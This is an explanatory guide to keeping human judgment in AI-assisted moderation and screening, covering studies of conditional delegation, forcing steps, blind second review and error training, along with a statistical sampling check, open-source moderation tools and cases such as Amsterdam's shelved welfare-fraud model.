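In *conditional delegation*, people decide in advance which items a model may handle alone and send the rest to a person or another tool. Lai, Carton and colleagues tested a keyword version in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022). If a moderator chooses the word "idiot", the system reports a comment only when it contains "idiot" and the model also classifies it as toxic. A plain keyword filter, which many Reddit moderators use, would report every comment containing the word, including "I was an idiot to sell that car".

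The experiment involved 240 online workers, few of whom knew much about AI. Half wrote rules for comments from Wikipedia, the source of the model's training data, and half for comments from Reddit, which the model had not been trained on. Participants could search for a word, read comments that contained it and decide whether to make it a rule. A quarter wrote plain keyword rules without the model. The others saw its predictions, and some also saw highlights or a list of the words that influenced the model most often. Everyone had to submit at least ten rules, which took about ten minutes.

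On both sites, the model's reports were more precise with the rules than without them. On Wikipedia, the reports made with the rules were also more precise than plain keyword filters. On Reddit, adding the model to the keywords brought no improvement over keywords alone. The model was much weaker on Reddit, where only 58% of its flags were right even at a threshold of 0.93, so few kinds of comment justified relying on it alone.

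Explanations did not help people write better rules. On Reddit, the group that saw the list of influential words did worse than the group with plain keywords, perhaps because many people copied from the list a common swear word that Reddit users also use harmlessly. Some of the best rules on Wikipedia used words that would be useless in a plain filter. For example, "you" worked well because the model usually distinguished insults containing the word from other uses of it.

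Suppose a filter flags 1,000 comments and 700 of the flags are right. A team's rules cover 400 of them, of which 360 are right. If the filter removes those 400 automatically, moderators have 40% less to review, but 40 harmless comments are removed unreviewed. The team has to decide whether the saved time is worth those mistakes. The remaining flags will also be less reliable than the original 1,000, and the rules cannot catch anything the filter misses.

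A non-technical team could write such rules if its software can combine a keyword with a model's flag. Like the thresholds that some Wikipedia communities set, the rules give control to people who know the content. Lai and colleagues expect experienced moderators to do better than their participants, but warn that people may write their own prejudices into the rules. Someone would have to recheck the rules whenever the model changes.

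### Judging before seeing the flag

A *forcing step* makes people think before they can accept advice, for example by hiding it until they have recorded their own answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) describes an experiment in which 199 people looked at photos of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI gave wrong advice a quarter of the time. Some participants saw the advice and an explanation immediately. Others saw the advice only after making their own choice, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button.

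When the AI was wrong about the ingredient, people followed it 64% of the time without a forcing step and 48% of the time with one. The share who chose the right ingredient rose from 8% to 27%. People with no AI got 49% of the same questions right, so the forcing steps recovered less than half of the lost accuracy.

Across all questions, accuracy was about the same with forcing steps (57%) as without them (56%). By a rough estimate from these figures, forcing steps reduced accuracy from about 72% to 67% when the AI was right, and would help overall only if the AI were right less than about 79% of the time. They also made the system seem more complex, and the reduction in errors was clear only among people who enjoy demanding mental work.

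Professionals who make their own decision before seeing an algorithm's advice may then ignore the advice. *Who Goes First?* (2022) reports an experiment in which 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI's help. Eight recorded a provisional diagnosis before they saw the AI's flags, and 11 saw the flags from the start. Both groups spent an average of about 190 seconds on each image, so the extra step took no measurable time. Those who decided first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and found it less useful. They changed only 70 of 10,560 findings after seeing the flags. Their accuracy was 90%, compared with 91% for the other group and 94% for the AI alone. With an AI this accurate, deciding first seems to have replaced some over-reliance with under-reliance.

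Other results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing steps failed to reduce the influence of biased AI advice on psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence. But Green and Chen found in a later experiment that people predicted defendants' behaviour best when they estimated it before and after seeing the score. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reports that in earlier research, the steps that reduced over-reliance most were often those people found frustrating.

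A reviewer's answer before seeing the algorithm's output may be worth keeping, even if the reviewer later changes it. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 150 people in Spain judged three criminal cases from witness statements. In the last case, the AI's assessment contradicted the statements. Of the people who judged this case before seeing the assessment, 66% were right. After seeing it, only 43% gave the right final verdict, not significantly better than the 34% among people who had seen the assessment first. An organisation could therefore save the first answer and send disagreements to a colleague. It should not automatically prefer the first answer, because people who saw the AI's assessment first did much better in the two cases where the AI was right.

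Recruiters can easily judge first by making a shortlist before they open the software's ranking. This is harder for moderators, because many of their queues contain only flagged posts, and hiding the score doesn't help much when they already know the software flagged every post. A team would have to mix in unflagged posts. Adding as many unflagged posts as flagged ones would double the work, so judging first is more practical for a sample than for the whole queue.

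### A second reviewer who does not see the flag

A second opinion adds little if the same wrong flag misleads both reviewers, which could easily happen even when both are experts. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% and 46% correctly.

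The risk of adopting a wrong answer from an AI may be especially high on difficult items. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a test on 122 low-confidence items, 76 of which the AI got wrong. People who saw the model's outputs adopted its wrong answers more often than not. Organisations most want a person's independent opinion on items like these.

Suppose a moderator who sees an algorithm's flags catches 40 out of 100 wrong flags, and a second moderator who sees neither the flags nor the first decision would judge 75 of the same 100 posts correctly. If their errors are independent, the second moderator will catch 45 of the 60 mistakes the first one missed. The real number would probably be lower, because some posts would mislead both moderators. No experiment appears to have tested blind second review with content moderators, so the size of the benefit is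 uncertain.

The method needs no special software, since a colleague can send the post without the flag. In a shift of 1,500 items, giving 5% of them a one-minute second review would take 75 minutes, so a small team could reserve these reviews for account closures and other serious decisions, plus a few random posts to find mistakes that nobody suspects.

### Training on known errors

General warnings make people check more but don't necessarily improve their decisions. In *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023), 93 people, mostly students, used a recruitment dashboard to choose five of ten applicants for each of two jobs. The dashboard overrated two applicants for each job and underrated one. Some participants read a warning that similar systems can make errors, with advice to check the details.

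In the first task, people who had read the warning opened an average of 15 detailed pages, compared with 8 in the control group. They did not choose significantly more of the right applicants in either task, but they rated their own decisions more highly. A manager who surveyed staff after such training could therefore think the training had worked when it had only made them more confident.

A specific warning gives people more to act on. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera et al., 2023), 225 people each judged 30 items, identifying fake hotel reviews, landscape types in satellite photos or bird species. Some received no help, some saw a simulated AI's answers, and some saw both the answers and notes about types of item the AI often got wrong. One such note read "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance".

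People who saw the notes were more accurate than people without AI in two of the three tasks. Part of the benefit came from items without notes, where people relied on the AI more. The notes prevented mistakes most clearly with two similar species of woodpecker. People could tell the birds apart without help, did worse when they saw the AI's answers, and did well again when they also had the notes. In the fake review task, the notes made no difference to accuracy on the reviews they described, probably because people who knew the AI was unreliable still could not tell which reviews were fake.

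Training on known errors should therefore work best for staff with the subject expertise to correct them. A moderator who speaks a dialect can allow for the filter misreading one of its words, while one who doesn't needs to know whom to ask. The list of errors doesn't have to come from an engineer; on Italian Wikipedia, a volunteer started a page of mistakes. A shared document with 20 real examples and an hour's discussion would be enough to begin, but someone should remove errors that the vendor has fixed.

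### Overrides with a recorded reason

The right to overrule a tool is of little use if agreeing with it is much easier, as when only overrides need a written reason. It is fairer to let staff overrule the tool with one click and to ask them for reasons in a random sample of all decisions, including those where they agreed with the tool.

Telling people that they are responsible for a decision may not improve it. A third group in the study by Kupfer and colleagues read that the law made them responsible for the decision and that they would answer questions about their reasons afterwards. They did not check more or make better choices than the control group. This was one announcement in a laboratory, so it is weak evidence about workplaces where colleagues regularly discuss the reasons for their decisions.

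Recorded reasons may be more useful for finding patterns than for making individuals careful. If staff give "reclaimed slur" as the reason for 40 overrides in a month, a manager can report a specific problem to the vendor. Choosing a reason from a short list might take only three seconds, but that would add 75 minutes to a shift of 1,500 decisions, which is another reason to sample.

*Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) describes software that saved each person's first diagnosis and confidence, the AI's answer, and the person's final diagnosis and confidence. An office could keep the same information in a spreadsheet, without the confidence ratings if time is short. Once someone has established the right answers for a sample of these cases, the office can calculate how often its staff switch to the tool's answer when it is right (s₁) and when it is wrong (s₂). These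 two rates determine whether advice helps. Override records alone cannot provide those rates, because the records omit mistakes that nobody noticed.

### A sampling check that any office can run

An office can estimate how often a model's flags are right without knowing how the model works. It needs two people who know the rules, a random sample of the flags and a spreadsheet.

1. Choose a period, such as the past month, and draw 200 flagged and 300 unflagged posts at random.
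2. Hide the scores, flags and earlier decisions, and shuffle the 500 posts together.
3. Have both people judge every post separately, with the surrounding conversation if possible.
4. Let them discuss the posts on which they disagree, or ask a third person to decide.
5. Reveal the flags and count the results.

Shuffling matters because two people who received only flagged posts would know what the software had decided. At one minute per post, the check takes each person a little over eight hours. It is unsuitable for suspected child sexual abuse material, which staff must not copy or pass around.

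Suppose 130 of the 200 flagged posts break the rules. The estimated precision is 130/200, or 65%. The usual margin of error for a share p in a random sample of n items is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

which here is about 0.07, or 7 percentage points. The true precision is probably between 58% and 72%. Halving the margin would take four times as many posts.

The margin of error covers only chance in sampling, not doubt about the right answers. If both reviewers call 120 of 200 posts violations and disagree about another 20, the measured precision could be anywhere from 60% to 70%, depending on how they settle those 20. Frequent disagreement suggests that the rule is unclear, which no vendor can fix.

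If none of the 300 unflagged posts breaks the rules, the filter may still be missing some violations. If 1% of all unflagged posts were violations, the chance of finding none in a sample of 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the true rate is probably below 1%. When a sample of n posts contains no violations, the upper limit on the rate is roughly 3/n.

In a million unflagged posts, 1% would be 10,000 violations. If the filter also flagged 10,000 posts in the same period and 65% of those flags were correct, it caught 6,500 violations and missed between 0 and 10,000. Its recall could then be anywhere from 39% to 100%. A sample this small gives a fairly good estimate of wrong flags but a poor one of missed violations. Lowering the limit from 1% to 0.1% would require reading about 3,000 unflagged posts and finding no violations. If the software shows scores, reading 100 posts just below the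 threshold is a quicker way to look for misses, although it gives no overall rate.

If only 40 of the 200 flagged posts are in a particular dialect, the margin of error for that dialect is about 15 percentage points, so a team worried about that dialect should draw a separate sample of it. When a team compares precision over time using 200 flagged posts each time, a fall from 65% to 58% could easily be chance, but a fall of 10 points or more probably reflects a real change.

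The results let a manager ask a vendor precise questions.

| What the check found | Question for the vendor |
|---|---|
| 35% of the flags were wrong | What precision do you measure for similar customers, at what threshold and on what data? |
| 30 of the 70 wrong flags involved the same reclaimed word | Can you correct this, or can we make an exception for the word? |
| Many violations scored just below the threshold | If we lower the threshold, how many more flags will we get? |
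| Flags in one language were wrong more often | Did you test this language, and who labelled the test posts? |
| Precision fell by 12 points in three months | Did the model change, and will you warn us before it changes again? |
| The filter missed hateful images and the ends of long posts | Which kinds of content do you check, and how much of each post? |

Vendors can still refuse to answer, as several American cities found. But a manager who has measured the flags no longer depends entirely on the vendor's figures, and can treat a refusal as a reason not to renew the contract.

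### Free tools and the skills they need

Small organisations can now get some of the software for these practices free. ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools) is a non-profit that publishes tools anyone can inspect, change and run on their own servers. In June 2026 it announced the first full version of its review system, Coop (*Coop 1.0*). Coop sends flagged posts to reviewers, records their decisions and can report child sexual abuse material to NCMEC. Administrators can require moderators to choose a policy reason before they act, which makes it easy to keep the records described above.

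One organisation with tens of millions of users estimates that running Coop itself cut its yearly spending on safety tools by about 95%. Juliet Shen, ROOST's head of product, said in Off Protocol's podcast interview *Policy Without Tools Is Just Poetry* that one platform with millions of messages runs Coop for under $200 a month. The host, Alex Garnett, estimated that a server with enough memory for a small installation costs about $10 a month. These figures exclude the wages of whoever maintains the software.

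A team still needs someone who can install Coop on a server and connect it to the forum. Garnett found the installation easy but noticed that there was no complete example of how to connect a source of posts, which Shen agreed was the missing piece of the documentation. ROOST's other main tool, Osprey, looks for patterns of abuse and applies automatic rules, but users have to learn its rule language. Shen said ROOST planned to add AI features to make this easier, and to build quality checks into Coop. Until those checks exist, teams have to run the sampling check themselves.

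ROOST also points to Musubi, a company that hosts Coop for customers. A team that uses Musubi does not have to run a server but depends on a vendor again. Platformer's *An overdue idea for making the internet safer just got the funding* explains that ROOST supplies tools rather than rules, so the team has to decide what to forbid in either case. Outside groups can help draft a team's rules. The Christchurch Call Foundation, for example, has offered policies on terrorist and violent extremist content.

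Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are the other main shared resource. Some of them classify posts according to a written policy, as does the feature that Discourse now recommends, so moderators can change what the model flags by editing the policy, without new training data. A downloaded model also stays the same until the team replaces it, whereas Perspective's customers could not stop its scores from changing or the service from closing. But someone has to provide a computer powerful enough to run the model, or pay a company to run it.

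A model may not apply a policy as its author intended, even if the policy is written in plain words. The Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) lists bias, made-up output and difficulty with sarcasm, humour and coded language among the risks of using language models as moderators. The Board also sees possible benefits, including better moderation in languages with little training data. In October 2026 it was still asking the public how best to test and audit such systems.

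As a useful first test, a team can try different wordings of its policy on half of the 500 posts from the sampling check, choose the best and then test it on the other half. If the team used all 500 to choose the wording, the result would look too good, because the wording might suit only those posts. The sample also contains a much larger share of flagged posts than the site does, so the team needs a fresh sample of live flags to measure precision. Once the model is running, this work requires patience and people who know the rules, but no programming.

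### When to leave the tool out

The simplest reason not to use a filter is that moderators can manage without one. Volunteers on a forum with 200 comments a day can read them all in about 33 minutes, at ten seconds each. A filter might save them 20 of those minutes, but they would have to test it, maintain it and accept that it will miss some violations.

On a busier site, a filter may be a poor use of moderators' time. The average time it takes to find a violation is

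review time per item / precision

If each review takes 20 seconds and 20% of users' reports are right, moderators find one violation every 100 seconds on average by reading reports. If only 5% of the filter's flags are right, they find one every 400 seconds by reading flags. They should clear the reports first, and raise the filter's threshold or switch it off if they never have time for its flags. Flags for serious harm that users rarely report may still be worth reviewing, even at 400 seconds per violation. Lai and colleagues tried a version of their model on a Reddit community, but the moderators asked them to shut it down because it raised so many false flags.

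When a wrong flag can seriously harm someone, the decision to use a tool should depend on how its use affects people. Sometimes the evidence is favourable. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* reports a randomised evaluation of 4,752 child-protection referrals in Northampton County over 14 months. Supervisors who received a risk score as well as the usual case records directed more services and foster-care placements to the children at highest risk. Showing supervisors the score reduced later reports of maltreatment, and the evaluation found no evidence that it widened racial disparities.

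Amsterdam's attempt to predict which welfare applications needed investigation went less well. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes a model with 15 inputs, of a type designed to show how it reaches its scores. The city first ran it on past applications and had experts recheck the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with non-Western nationalities as people with Western ones. After the city adjusted the training data, most of this gap disappeared in tests.

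From June to August 2023 the city used the adjusted model on all new applications. The bias returned in the opposite direction, with Dutch applicants now more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones. Women were 22% more likely to be wrongly flagged than men. The number of investigations rose, although the model was supposed to reduce it, and the share that found a problem barely changed. The city shelved the model that November.

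Amsterdam had technical staff and an explainable model, but it still could not predict how the model would behave in use. It was able to stop using the model because it had counted the mistaken flags in each group. Rotterdam used a risk-scoring model on welfare recipients from 2017 until it put the system on hold in 2021. The city told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code designed to test whether the model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately.

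An office without analysts can copy the most useful part of Amsterdam's method. Before a tool affects anyone, experienced staff can judge a sample of cases without seeing its output, then use their judgments to compare the tool's mistakes with those of the existing process. If the tool does well enough to try live, the office should keep handling some randomly chosen cases in the old way. Amsterdam did not, so it could no longer compare the two processes on the same applications. The office should also write down beforehand what results would make it stop, such as more wrongful investigations or a larger gap between groups. If it can't test the tool this way and someone could lose their benefits or job because of a wrong flag, it should not use the tool.
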